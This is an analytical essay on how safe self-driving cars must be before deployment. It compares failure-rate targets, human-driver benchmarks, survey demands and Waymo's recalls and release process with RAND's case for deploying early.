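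Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose the strictest target, a limit of one death per billion hours. This is about 1/400 of the American death rate in 2022, not the thousandth they intend, because they overstate the human death rate. They offer no survey to show that society will tolerate far fewer deaths from machines than from people, or that a thousandfold reduction would be enough. They also take the probability of a wing detaching in mid-air, which is only one of many kinds of aircraft failure, and apply it to all deaths from driving.

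They are also unclear about which deaths count. They usually include any fatality, but in one passage they count only those that result from the car's own unsafe decisions. The Tempe crash, in which a motorcyclist hit a yielding Waymo from behind, would count under the first definition but probably not under the second.

The table converts the hourly figures using a speed of 30 miles per hour. Airliners fly much faster than that, so the aviation rows show what the same hourly rate would mean for a car.

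| Source | Failure covered | Per hour | Per mile at 30 mph | Nines per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, each condition | System failure that normally destroys the aircraft | 10^−9 | 3.3 × 10^−11 | 10.5 |
| Aviation, all conditions together | The same | 10^−7 | 3.3 × 10^−9 | 8.5 |
| ISO 26262, level D | Random hardware failure that defeats a safety function | 10^−8 | 3.3 × 10^−10 | 9.5 |
| ISO 26262, levels B and C | The same | 10^−7 | 3.3 × 10^−9 | 8.5 |
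| EU footnote | Death | 10^−7 | 3.3 × 10^−9 | 8.5 |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Death | 10^−9 | 3.3 × 10^−11 | 10.5 |
| American drivers, 2025 | Death | 3.3 × 10^−7 | 1.1 × 10^−8 | 8.0 |

Only the last three rows are comparable, because they all count deaths. The EU figure is about a third of the American death rate, and the figure from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is a hundredth of the EU figure.

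An hourly limit also allows slower cars more deaths per mile. The EU figure allows 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles at 15 miles per hour and 0.17 at 60. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, it would allow 0.9 deaths at an average speed of 30 miles per hour and 1.8 at 15. The fleet was in at least two fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet that exactly met the limit at 30 miles per hour would have two or more deaths 23% of the time, so the record doesn't show whether Waymo meets it.

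### Positive risk balance

The best-known comparative target comes from the German government's Ethics Commission. In *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the commission holds that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which it calls a positive balance of risks. If that balance is fundamentally positive, the commission does not consider technically unavoidable risks a reason to keep the cars off the road. It says introducing them may even be ethically required, though it is wary of forcing anyone to use them.

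The rule sets a minimum, and it asks for a promise of less harm, so a well-founded forecast could satisfy it. It doesn't specify a margin or how to add up different kinds of harm. If H and R are the human and robotaxi rates for each kind of harm, and w is the weight given to that kind, the balance is positive when

Σ w × (H − R) > 0.

The weights given to deaths and injuries can decide the result. In 2022, the United States had 52 injury crashes and 1.33 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Suppose self-driving cars had half as many injury crashes, 26, but 20% more deaths, 1.60, over the same distance. The balance is positive if a death counts as much as 50 injury crashes and negative if it counts as much as 100. The Ethics Commission puts human life above property but doesn't say how many injuries should count as much as one death.

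### Which human driver should count

"Human driving" could mean driving as it is, including drunk and distracted drivers. It could also mean a sober, attentive driver, or one in a new car with automatic emergency braking. Nobody publishes the mileage of sober, attentive drivers, so the following example assumes a mix. Suppose impaired or distracted people drive 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often as everyone else. If the average is 3.3 crash involvements per million miles, the attentive drivers' rate is

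3.3 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 10) = 2.3.

Suppose also that a new car lowers any driver's crash rate by 14%, the difference in property damage claims in the Swiss Re study. The table compares each benchmark with a self-driving car that has 2.1 crash involvements per million miles.

| Human benchmark | Crash involvements per million miles | Self-driving car's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver, average car | 3.3 | 36% lower |
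| Average driver, new car | 2.8 | 26% lower |
| Attentive driver, average car | 2.3 | 8% lower |
| Attentive driver, new car | 2.0 | 7% higher |

The same car passes three of these tests and fails the fourth. It also has twice as many crashes as six nines would allow.

If the aim is to reduce total harm, the right benchmark is whoever would otherwise have driven the trip. For someone leaving a bar at midnight, that might be a drunk driver, and a robotaxi that crashes as often as the average driver would be much safer. For someone who would have taken a taxi, it is a professional who is probably sober. The average driver is a reasonable benchmark only if robotaxis replace a representative sample of all driving.

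The argument for using the attentive driver as the benchmark is that drunk driving is illegal, so it seems odd to let a machine crash more because some people break that law. The EU's reference to competent and careful driving reflects this view. However, a regulator who insisted on this benchmark would reject some cars that would reduce crashes, including any with a rate between 2.3 and 3.3 in the example.

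According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo uses both kinds of benchmark to decide whether to release new software. It compares the predicted crash rate with a benchmark from human crash data, and the car's responses to other people's mistakes with those of a reference driver, such as its model of an unimpaired human who is watching the hazard. Using both prevents a good average crash rate from hiding slow reactions, but the paper doesn't give the pass marks.

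The choice of benchmark matters less for Waymo than for a car close to the human average. In the least favorable version of the injury comparison, Waymo had 1.05 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 1.99. With the same assumed mix of drivers, and the 20% reduction in injury claims for new cars, an attentive driver in a new car would have 1.10. Waymo would still be slightly better than that driver, and far better if its published figures were used.

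### How much safer people want the cars to be

In surveys, people generally ask for more than a positive risk balance. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Respondents found the risk tolerable only if self-driving vehicles were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. About half wanted the risk to be two orders of magnitude below the current level.

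Applying those factors to police-reported crash involvements gives a tolerable level of about 0.7 per million miles, or 6.1 to 6.2 nines, while a hundredfold reduction is 7.5 nines. The tolerable level is slightly stricter than six nines but far less strict than a thousandfold improvement. Waymo's published injury rate is 5.6 times better than the human benchmark, which is enough to meet the smaller factor, but its rate of police-reportable crashes, as counted by IIHS, is only 3.2 times better.

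*Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) surveyed American drivers online. Most rated themselves safer than average, and most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed they were. They set this condition for feeling reasonably safe riding in one, for buying one, and for allowing such cars on public roads.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants in all. As passengers, people wanted more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver, and the safer they believed their own driving to be, the more safety they required. Shariff and colleagues attribute these demands to distrust of algorithms and people's tendency to overrate themselves, two biases that proved hard to overcome.

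In Inverse's *Who's afraid of driverless cars?*, Bonnefon explains the second bias. If only 2% of drivers think they are below average, only 2% will want a car that is slightly better than average. This may be a little unfair to drivers, because when a small minority causes a large share of crashes, most people really are safer than average. In the example above, 95% of miles have a crash rate below the average. A careful driver can reasonably refuse a car that only just beats the average, but many people overestimate how careful they are.

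These findings could support a strict target in two ways. Public demand might be a reason for the target, because the people exposed to a risk should have a say in how large it is. Or it might only be a constraint, because the cars can't reduce crashes if people refuse to ride in them or campaign to ban them, whatever their failure rate.

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether people would still make the demand if they had accurate information. If they make it only because they overrate their own driving, it is a poor reason for a target. But someone could know all the figures and still object more strongly to a risk that a company imposes for profit than to one they take by driving. Regulators have to weigh that objection, though it doesn't by itself justify a factor of five or a hundred.

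Riders who want a hundredfold improvement in safety can stay out of the cars, so their demand doesn't have to become a rule for everyone. Pedestrians can't avoid the cars, so they have a stronger claim to be heard. Surveys about buying or riding in a car don't measure what risk people would accept as pedestrians.

People's safety demands can also change with experience. The Ethics Commission recalls that people feared system failures when electronically controlled elevators were new, but now use them without worrying. This is a reason not to base a permanent target on today's survey results. The JRC says manufacturers may take into account that people are less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles, but it doesn't require them to.

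### Whether an untestable target can be enforced

Proving a limit of one death per billion hours with 95% confidence requires 90 billion miles without a death, or more than four centuries of driving at Waymo's pace in June 2026. Even the EU figure requires 900 million miles, or a little over four years at that pace. European rules let manufacturers register only 1,500 fully automated vehicles of a type each year, apart from a new exception for valet parking. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would need five and a half years without a death to prove the EU figure. Critics can fairly object that a regulator can't enforce a number when nobody will know for years whether a car meets it.

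Defenders of strict numerical targets can reply that aviation has enforced one for decades without proving it by test flights. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so it lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", which means defining every requirement, checking that the requirements are complete, and verifying that the design meets them. This process has to be more rigorous when a failure would have worse consequences. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation regulators ask for evidence that software developers followed good practice, not for statistical proof that the software is free of dangerous design faults.

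Inspectors can enforce such a standard by examining the design, without waiting for an accident. The FAA gives an example in which two failures together would cause a catastrophe. The first has a probability of 2.5 in ten million per flight. The second can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already present is 4 in 1,000. The combined probability is one in a billion per flight, but the design does not comply because the rules cap the chance of the hidden failure at 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer would have to inspect the part more often or make it more reliable.

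Failure-rate targets work well for hardware. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor or chip fails, and then work out how often two fail together. These targets work less well for driving software. Bishop and colleagues point out that established ways of verifying conventional software against specific requirements are much less useful for machine learning. Engineers can specify what a brake controller must do for every input, but nobody can write a complete specification for recognizing a pedestrian.

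They prefer the approach of Britain's nuclear regulator, which asks for both evidence of good development and independent checks that include statistical testing. But the individual systems in a nuclear plant usually have less extreme targets, because the plant's safety depends on several layers of protection. Aviation's numbers are also supported by a long service record. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft safety in service has remained acceptable when those values are used together with fail-safe design.

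A limit such as one failure per billion hours is therefore useful for designing a car's brakes, sensors and computers, but it can't be the pass mark for the whole car. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet combine all of a self-driving car's risks into a single figure, and they expect industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks later. An injury-crash limit would be a practical first step, because a fleet the size of Waymo's can test it within weeks.

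## Harms and duties that an average rate leaves out

Suppose human drivers seriously injure 20 people per 100 million miles, and two robotaxi companies each cut that to 10. If each crash injures one person, both fleets also have the same crash rate, which is seven nines per mile.

| Serious injuries per 100 million miles | In cars | On foot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
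| First fleet | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Second fleet | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Someone who cares only about the total should be indifferent between the fleets. But a pedestrian, who can't opt out as a rider can, should prefer the first fleet because it halves their risk of being hit, while the second doubles it.

If both fleets are available, a regulator can choose the first without increasing total injuries. The choice is harder if the only alternative to the second fleet is human driving. Banning the second fleet would then prevent four pedestrian injuries but lead to 14 more injuries to people in cars. Adding up harms would justify the ban only if a pedestrian's injury counted more than 3.5 times as much as an occupant's.

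### Koopman's case against a single number

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that weighing one group's injuries against another's is the wrong method. His *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats beating the human average as one of several constraints, all of which a fleet must meet. The fleet must also avoid shifting risk onto an identifiable group, drive as defensively as a competent professional, and obey traffic laws unless there is good reason not to. It must not drive in ways that could lose a human driver their license, or have unresolved defects that would justify a recall. Finally, it must follow industry safety standards and not increase the transport system's overall harm per person.

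Koopman supports this with an extreme thought experiment. He imagines that self-driving cars replace all human drivers and cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone who still dies is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject this outcome, even though 30,000 fewer people would die each year.

That prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the public would be right. Much of Koopman's argument is about acceptance. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, he says people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. The moral argument is stronger when the harm is avoidable. A company that knows its cars run red lights near schools should fix them, even if their average safety record elsewhere is good.

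The constraints are hard to apply. If a regulator compared a fleet with human drivers for 20 separate groups of road users, and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, the fleet would have a 64% chance of failing at least one test even if it was no worse for any group. A strict veto could also keep a fleet off the road even if the fleet would prevent many more injuries than it caused.

Waymo's record so far looks very different from the second fleet's, since its reported reductions in injury crashes are larger for pedestrians and cyclists than overall. But these averages could hide a higher risk to a small group, such as road workers. If a group is involved in one in a thousand of human drivers' injury crashes, human drivers would have had about one such crash over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. A fleet that tripled the group's risk would have had only a 37% chance of showing a statistically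 significant increase over that distance.

Investigators can examine questions about a single crash that a crash count can't answer. In January 2026, one of Waymo's cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The agencies can examine whether the car should have slowed down before it detected the child.

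### Dangerous driving that adds no crash

A crash count can leave out much of what a car did. In October 2023, a Cruise car rolled to the curb with a pedestrian pinned underneath. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) notes that a human would probably have stopped. The dragging may have made the pedestrian's injuries much worse, but the crash counts as one involvement with or without it.

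Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International that Cruise had to shut down its service even though it claimed its data showed a dramatic advantage over human drivers. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a good average isn't enough. The advantage was the company's own claim, and Chen and Shladover's comparison with ride-hail drivers contradicted it. The state was also considering claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash.

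Waymo's trouble with school buses is a better test because the company's average crash rate is good. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, gives the cause. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

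The release put the fault in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations between September 25 and November 14, 2025, and no collisions. If the fleet was driving about 3 million miles a week, that is one citation every 1.8 million miles, or 6.3 nines per mile. If a car met a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, the fleet would have had about 2,200 encounters and received a citation in one of every 180, which is only 2.3 nines per encounter. The actual failure rate may be higher, since the first known violation didn't lead to a citation.

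Austin's school district counted 19 passings. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road, according to The Robot Report. Five of the 19 came after Waymo assured the district that its updates would fix the problem. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

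Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 17, 2025, but the violations continued. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, records that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that the Waymo was the first to stop.

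Human drivers break this law too, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often they do before deciding on the recall. But the recall report gives neither that rate nor Waymo's own rate per encounter, so outsiders can't compare them. A careful driver would have stayed stopped whatever other drivers did. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

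### Faults that a whole fleet shares

On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into the same construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. If one human driver in a thousand would make that mistake, independently of other drivers, the chance that three particular drivers would all make it is one in a billion. Three cars running the same software are much more likely to all make the same mistake.

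The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's DMV then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused its freeway service in other states.

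The DMV told KQED, for *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that Waymo's cars had also entered active construction zones in May. The November incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed, the DMV said. In a letter about the earlier recall, NHTSA had warned that cars running the software might enter a closed zone and "continue driving at speed". The new recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

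A second recall filed the same day concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on November 6.

Waymo's cars also shared a weakness on faster roads, where they could slow for a flooded lane but fail to stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

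An average rate can be a poor guide to this kind of risk. Suppose one fleet kills one person a year in unrelated crashes, while another has a 1% chance each year of a bad release that kills 100 people before anyone can stop it. Both average one death a year. But the second fleet has a 90% chance of going ten years without a death, and its record would look far better than the first fleet's until a bad release happened.

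A fleet can also stop all at once. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, many Waymos stopped and together jammed major intersections, whereas one stationary car would have been a nuisance. Zipper reports that the engineer Missy Cummings suggested the remote staff may have contributed. A staff large enough for an ordinary day may be too small if every car needs help at the same moment.

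The best reply to worries about shared faults is that a company can fix them in every car at once. Waymo installed its school-bus update on 3,067 cars in 12 days, and nobody could retrain that many human drivers so fast. This is a large advantage when the fix works, but with school buses and construction zones, the dangerous behavior came back after Waymo had acted. The speed of an update is therefore little evidence that it solved the problem.

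### When a ride goes wrong without a crash

Besides steering and braking, human drivers notice when a passenger is ill and can move the car when a firefighter shouts at them. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that removing the driver greatly widens what safety has to cover, because existing standards assume a human is supervising.

Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, make a similar argument from their experience at the ride-hail company Lyft, where both worked on safety. They accept that robotaxis crash less, and describe four other ways in which a ride can fail:

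- **The car gets in the way of help.** A Waymo held up an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer climbed in and moved it.
- **Nobody protects a vulnerable rider.** Teenagers hung out of the windows of a moving robotaxi, which kept driving.
- **The rider has no safe way out.** If somebody threatens the people inside, the car's usual response is to stop and connect them to support staff.
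- **The street loses a witness.** A burglar used a Waymo as a getaway car, with no driver to notice.

They trace all four to companies removing the driver, who was a safeguard as well as a source of danger, without replacing the safeguard. They also acknowledge that many riders, especially women, feel safer without a stranger at the wheel.

The blocked ambulance is the strongest of these cases. A one-minute delay could kill someone, and the death would not appear in any robotaxi crash statistic. NHTSA was concerned enough to write to the industry about the problem in July 2026. The evidence for the other three cases is weaker, because Yarin and Anand give examples without comparable figures for human-driven taxis. Waymo called 911 about 99 times in its first nine months in Austin, or about once every three days, for passengers who had passed out or couldn't get out. A good driver might have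 made some of those calls too. The loss of witnesses is the most speculative case, since a robotaxi's cameras can also help the police.

Yarin and Anand want the industry to first agree on names for these harms so that companies can count them. Most could then be measured as rates, as crashes are, such as blocked emergency vehicles per million miles or unanswered calls for help per thousand trips. Their objection to using the crash rate alone is therefore compatible with measuring failure rates.

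### How Waymo decides that a release is safe enough

The industry usually defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that no remaining hazard is unacceptable. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) says this amounts to being "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and compares it to calling food non-toxic. He imagines a city full of robotaxis that drive like average 18-year-olds. They would crash more than today's mix of drivers, but might have no specific defect that would justify a recall.

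According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo reviews twelve criteria before it approves a release, and the predicted crash rate is only one of them. A fleet that drove like average 18-year-olds should fail that criterion.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | How it sets or applies the target |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards and their causes | A risk target for each cause |
| Cybersecurity | Ways to attack the system | Ease of attack against severity |
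| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests | Staff track failures above "very low" risk |
| Collision avoidance | Responses to other people's mistakes | Minimum score against a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles, by severity | Comparison with a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Target rates |
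| Rules of the road | Traffic violations | Minimum scores, and rates per mile or encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists and others | Qualitative judgment against targets |
| High severity | Situations that could cause grave injuries | Coverage of known situations, and performance in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs | Worst plausible outcome of each bug |
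| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behavior | Deadlines for resolving issues above "very low" risk |
| Field safety | New problems on the road | Continuous monitoring, with power to suspend service |

Several of Waymo's criteria match Koopman's constraints. Waymo looks separately at pedestrians and traffic laws, and it treats a blocked road as a safety problem. No criterion automatically outranks the others.

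Three groups inside the company take part in the decision. The specialists responsible for each method propose targets and report how the release performed. A steering committee of senior managers reviews their reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board approves the targets before each evaluation, so nobody should be able to lower one after seeing the results.

The board can also approve a release with limits on how many miles the fleet may drive and where. If the rate of serious crashes could be as high as 0.1 per million miles, a cap of ten million miles would keep the expected number to at most one while the company learned more.

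The school-bus fault shows how the process works when a release goes wrong. The prerelease checks didn't stop the August 2025 software, but Waymo's monitoring picked up the first violation on September 22. A field safety committee decided on a fix 38 days later. On December 2, 71 days after the first violation, the Safety Board decided on a recall. NHTSA had opened an investigation on October 17, before either decision.

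### Who checks the company

One objection is that Waymo sets its own safety targets and judges whether it has met them. The company doesn't publish all the targets, so readers can't tell whether they are strict. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

A safety case is meant to make such judgments open to challenge. It breaks the claim that a car is safe enough into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. A critic can then dispute a particular step, such as the assumption that a car will recognize every school bus. At Waymo, a team separate from the people who run the tests writes the safety case. Experts inside the company check it, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

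This separation reduces the temptation for people to grade their own work generously, but everyone involved still works within Waymo's process. An outside auditor can add independence, as the German firm TÜV SÜD did for Waymo's remote assistance program. That audit was favorable, but the wrong answer about the Austin school bus came afterward, in January 2026. The error shows that checking whether a company has good procedures is different from measuring how often its staff give the right answer, though one error doesn't discredit an audit.

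Outsiders can check results more easily than targets. Teoh and colleagues checked Waymo's crash record, and the Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that filmed passing cars. Nobody has similar evidence for most of the other criteria. A regulator could narrow the gap by requiring companies to state their targets in advance and publish how each release performed against them.

### What the law requires

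None of the British, UN or American rules described here sets a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars. The EU's indicative figure for deaths comes closest, but manufacturers can use another measure.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. The first is for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the second is for them to make the country's roads safer than they would otherwise be. Self-driving cars could meet the second aim but not the first, for example if they replaced many drunk drivers but drove worse than careful ones. The Act doesn't set a number for either aim, but it allows ministers to put one in the statement.

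UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in countries that adopt it, requires that the system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance includes a model of a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognize a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. These times help determine which crashes were preventable, but they don't limit how many a fleet may have. A broader draft regulation on automated driving, which a UN working party endorsed in January 2026, relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring on the road.

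In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, but there is no federal driving test for the software. NHTSA can demand a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Recalls suit faults like the one with school buses, but they are much less useful against a fleet that crashes too often for no identifiable reason, as Koopman's 18-year-olds would.

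States decide whether the cars may operate. California's freeway ban shows that its regulators can act on dangerous behavior before anyone is hurt, even if Waymo's overall crash rate is low. The ban has a drawback, because some riders will make the same freeway trips with human drivers. But it applies only to the roads where the problem occurred, and Waymo can have it lifted by showing that the fault has been fixed.

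A second California agency, the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), reviews how companies protect passengers. It approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan in August (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The state's new driving rules also add readiness criteria for permits and standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News.

Some of those rules contain numbers, but the numbers concern emergencies. Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Police can also cite the company for its cars' traffic violations, whether or not the violations cause a crash.

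## Whether to deploy before the rate is proven

Proving that a car rarely kills takes so long that somebody has to decide whether to allow it on the road before the proof exists. Many people think waiting is the more dangerous choice. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human drivers are killing people now. Last year 36,640 people died on American roads, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.
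2. A somewhat safer self-driving car would kill fewer people over the same miles.
3. Self-driving cars improve faster once many of them are on the road.
4. So keeping them off the road until they are nearly perfect costs lives.

The blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* estimates that a year's delay would lead to the loss of 10,000 to 20,000 American lives. The estimate concerns a future fleet. If a delay pushes back the whole growth of self-driving by a year, the number of lives lost is the number the mature fleet would save in a year. Today's fleet is far too small to save that many. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and average American drivers would cause about two deaths a year driving that much.

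This reasoning applies only where a lack of permission is what limits the fleet's size. That is probably the case in New York, where the mayor let Waymo's testing permit expire. Elsewhere, the fleet's size also depends on money. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that the company will spend part of $5 billion in new debt on growing from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027.

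### RAND's estimate

The best-known calculation comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. The report compares allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates how many people would die if the user's assumptions were right. The user supplies the growth in travel, the safety of ordinary cars, how fast people adopt self-driving cars, how much extra driving those cars cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can be upgraded. Kalra and Groves stress that the model doesn't predict any of these inputs.

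Across the 500 combinations tested, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all of them over about 15 years and in all of them over about 30 years, sometimes by more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
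| Later safety | About 90% safer by 2035 | |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The same article discloses that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

### What the result depends on

In its simplest form, the number of lives saved in a year is

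D × s × i,

where D is the number of people who would die that year without self-driving cars, s is the cars' share of all miles, and i is their improvement over human drivers. Suppose D stays constant, s rises in a straight line to 80% and stops there, and the early cars improve steadily from 10% to 90%. Setting D to 52,400 (more than today's toll, because RAND's scenario has travel growing) reproduces the 1.1 million lives for the early launch. It gives 566,000 for the late one, which is close to RAND's figure. This cruder model makes it easy to change one assumption at a time.

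| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Launch in 2020 at 10% safer, 90% safer by 2035 | 1.10 million |
| The same, but 10% *more* dangerous than human drivers at launch | 1.09 million |
| Launch in 2020 at 10% safer, no improvement until 2040, then 90% safer | 0.96 million |
| Launch in 2020 at 10% safer, no improvement ever | 0.13 million |
| Launch in 2040 at 90% safer | 0.57 million |
| Launch in 2025 at 90% safer, after testing alone, with 30 years to reach 80% of miles | 1.13 million |

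How safe self-driving cars are at launch hardly affects total deaths, because so few of them are on the road in the first years. Cars that started out 10% worse than human drivers would cause about 40 extra deaths in the 18 months before they became safer than human drivers. The number of deaths is therefore almost no reason to require that the cars be better than human drivers on their first day. Most people want that minimum, but it needs a different argument, such as a duty not to expose people to a car known to be worse.

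The head start in adoption matters much more. Even if the early cars don't improve until 2040, they keep three quarters of their advantage over the late launch. The advantage disappears if they never improve, or if the wait is short. In the last row, developers reach 90% after five years of testing, and launching early has no advantage over waiting. *The Enemy of Good* allows for this case, but calls such rapid improvement without widespread deployment implausible.

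### What has happened since

Waymo's record looks more like that exception than Kalra and Groves expected. Kusano and colleagues found an 80% reduction in injury crashes in the data to October 2023, which covered only 7.1 million rider-only miles, about as far as Americans drive in 70 seconds. Waymo had achieved most of its improvement through supervised testing, simulation and a very small service. Its mileage has since grown 38-fold, but the reduction has hardly changed.

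The third premise could still be true. Google and Waymo needed more than a decade to get that far, the rate of airbag crashes fell as the fleet grew, and going from 80% to 99% may require the rare events that only a large fleet encounters. But the evidence weakens the claim that a strict standard would have led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. A rule requiring 75% fewer injury crashes would have delayed Waymo by perhaps three years, at a time when its service was tiny. However, the evidence that Waymo met that standard came from the same service the rule would have delayed.

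Adoption has been far slower than in RAND's early-launch scenario. If their share of driving in that scenario grew linearly, self-driving cars would now account for 12% of American miles. Waymo's share is about 0.006%. S&P Global Mobility forecasts that autonomous vehicles will make up 0.5% of the American light-vehicle market by 2035, according to The New Republic.

### A threshold nobody can check

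RAND's model assumes the 10% improvement is already known. By the formula in Kalra and Paddock's earlier study, showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles of driving, which would take Waymo about 250 years at its present pace. Kalra conceded in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

A regulator who asks for *proof* that a car is 10% safer is in practice asking for a car that is many times safer, because only a very large difference shows up in the miles a company can drive before launch. A permissive policy therefore has to accept somebody's judgment that the car is probably a little better. The table above suggests that a modest error in that judgment would cause few deaths, provided the company or the regulator catches and corrects it while the fleet is small.

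*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) called the argument from delay perhaps the strongest case against slowing down for ethical reasons, but objected that the safety benefits were still speculative because no automated car had driven far enough to prove them. Automated cars have since driven far enough to prove that they reduce injuries, but not that they reduce deaths.

### Extra miles, safer miles and backlash

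The second premise applies "over the same miles", but self-driving cars may increase total driving, and not only through empty trips between riders. In Zipper's example, self-driving cars are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30%, so crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). If the cars were only 10% safer, an increase in driving of about 11% would cancel the benefit. The slogan that any improvement saves lives leaves out this effect, though RAND's model can include it.

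Which miles the cars replace also matters. According to Henry Liu, the University of Michigan engineer whom Zipper interviewed, Waymo has mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Replacing those miles doesn't prevent deaths on rural highways. *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* ends by saying that eleven Waymos could have saved those eleven people. That would be true only if somebody had known which eleven cars to replace. Eleven Waymos together drive about 570,000 miles a year, and average American drivers covering that distance each year would cause one death about every 160 years.

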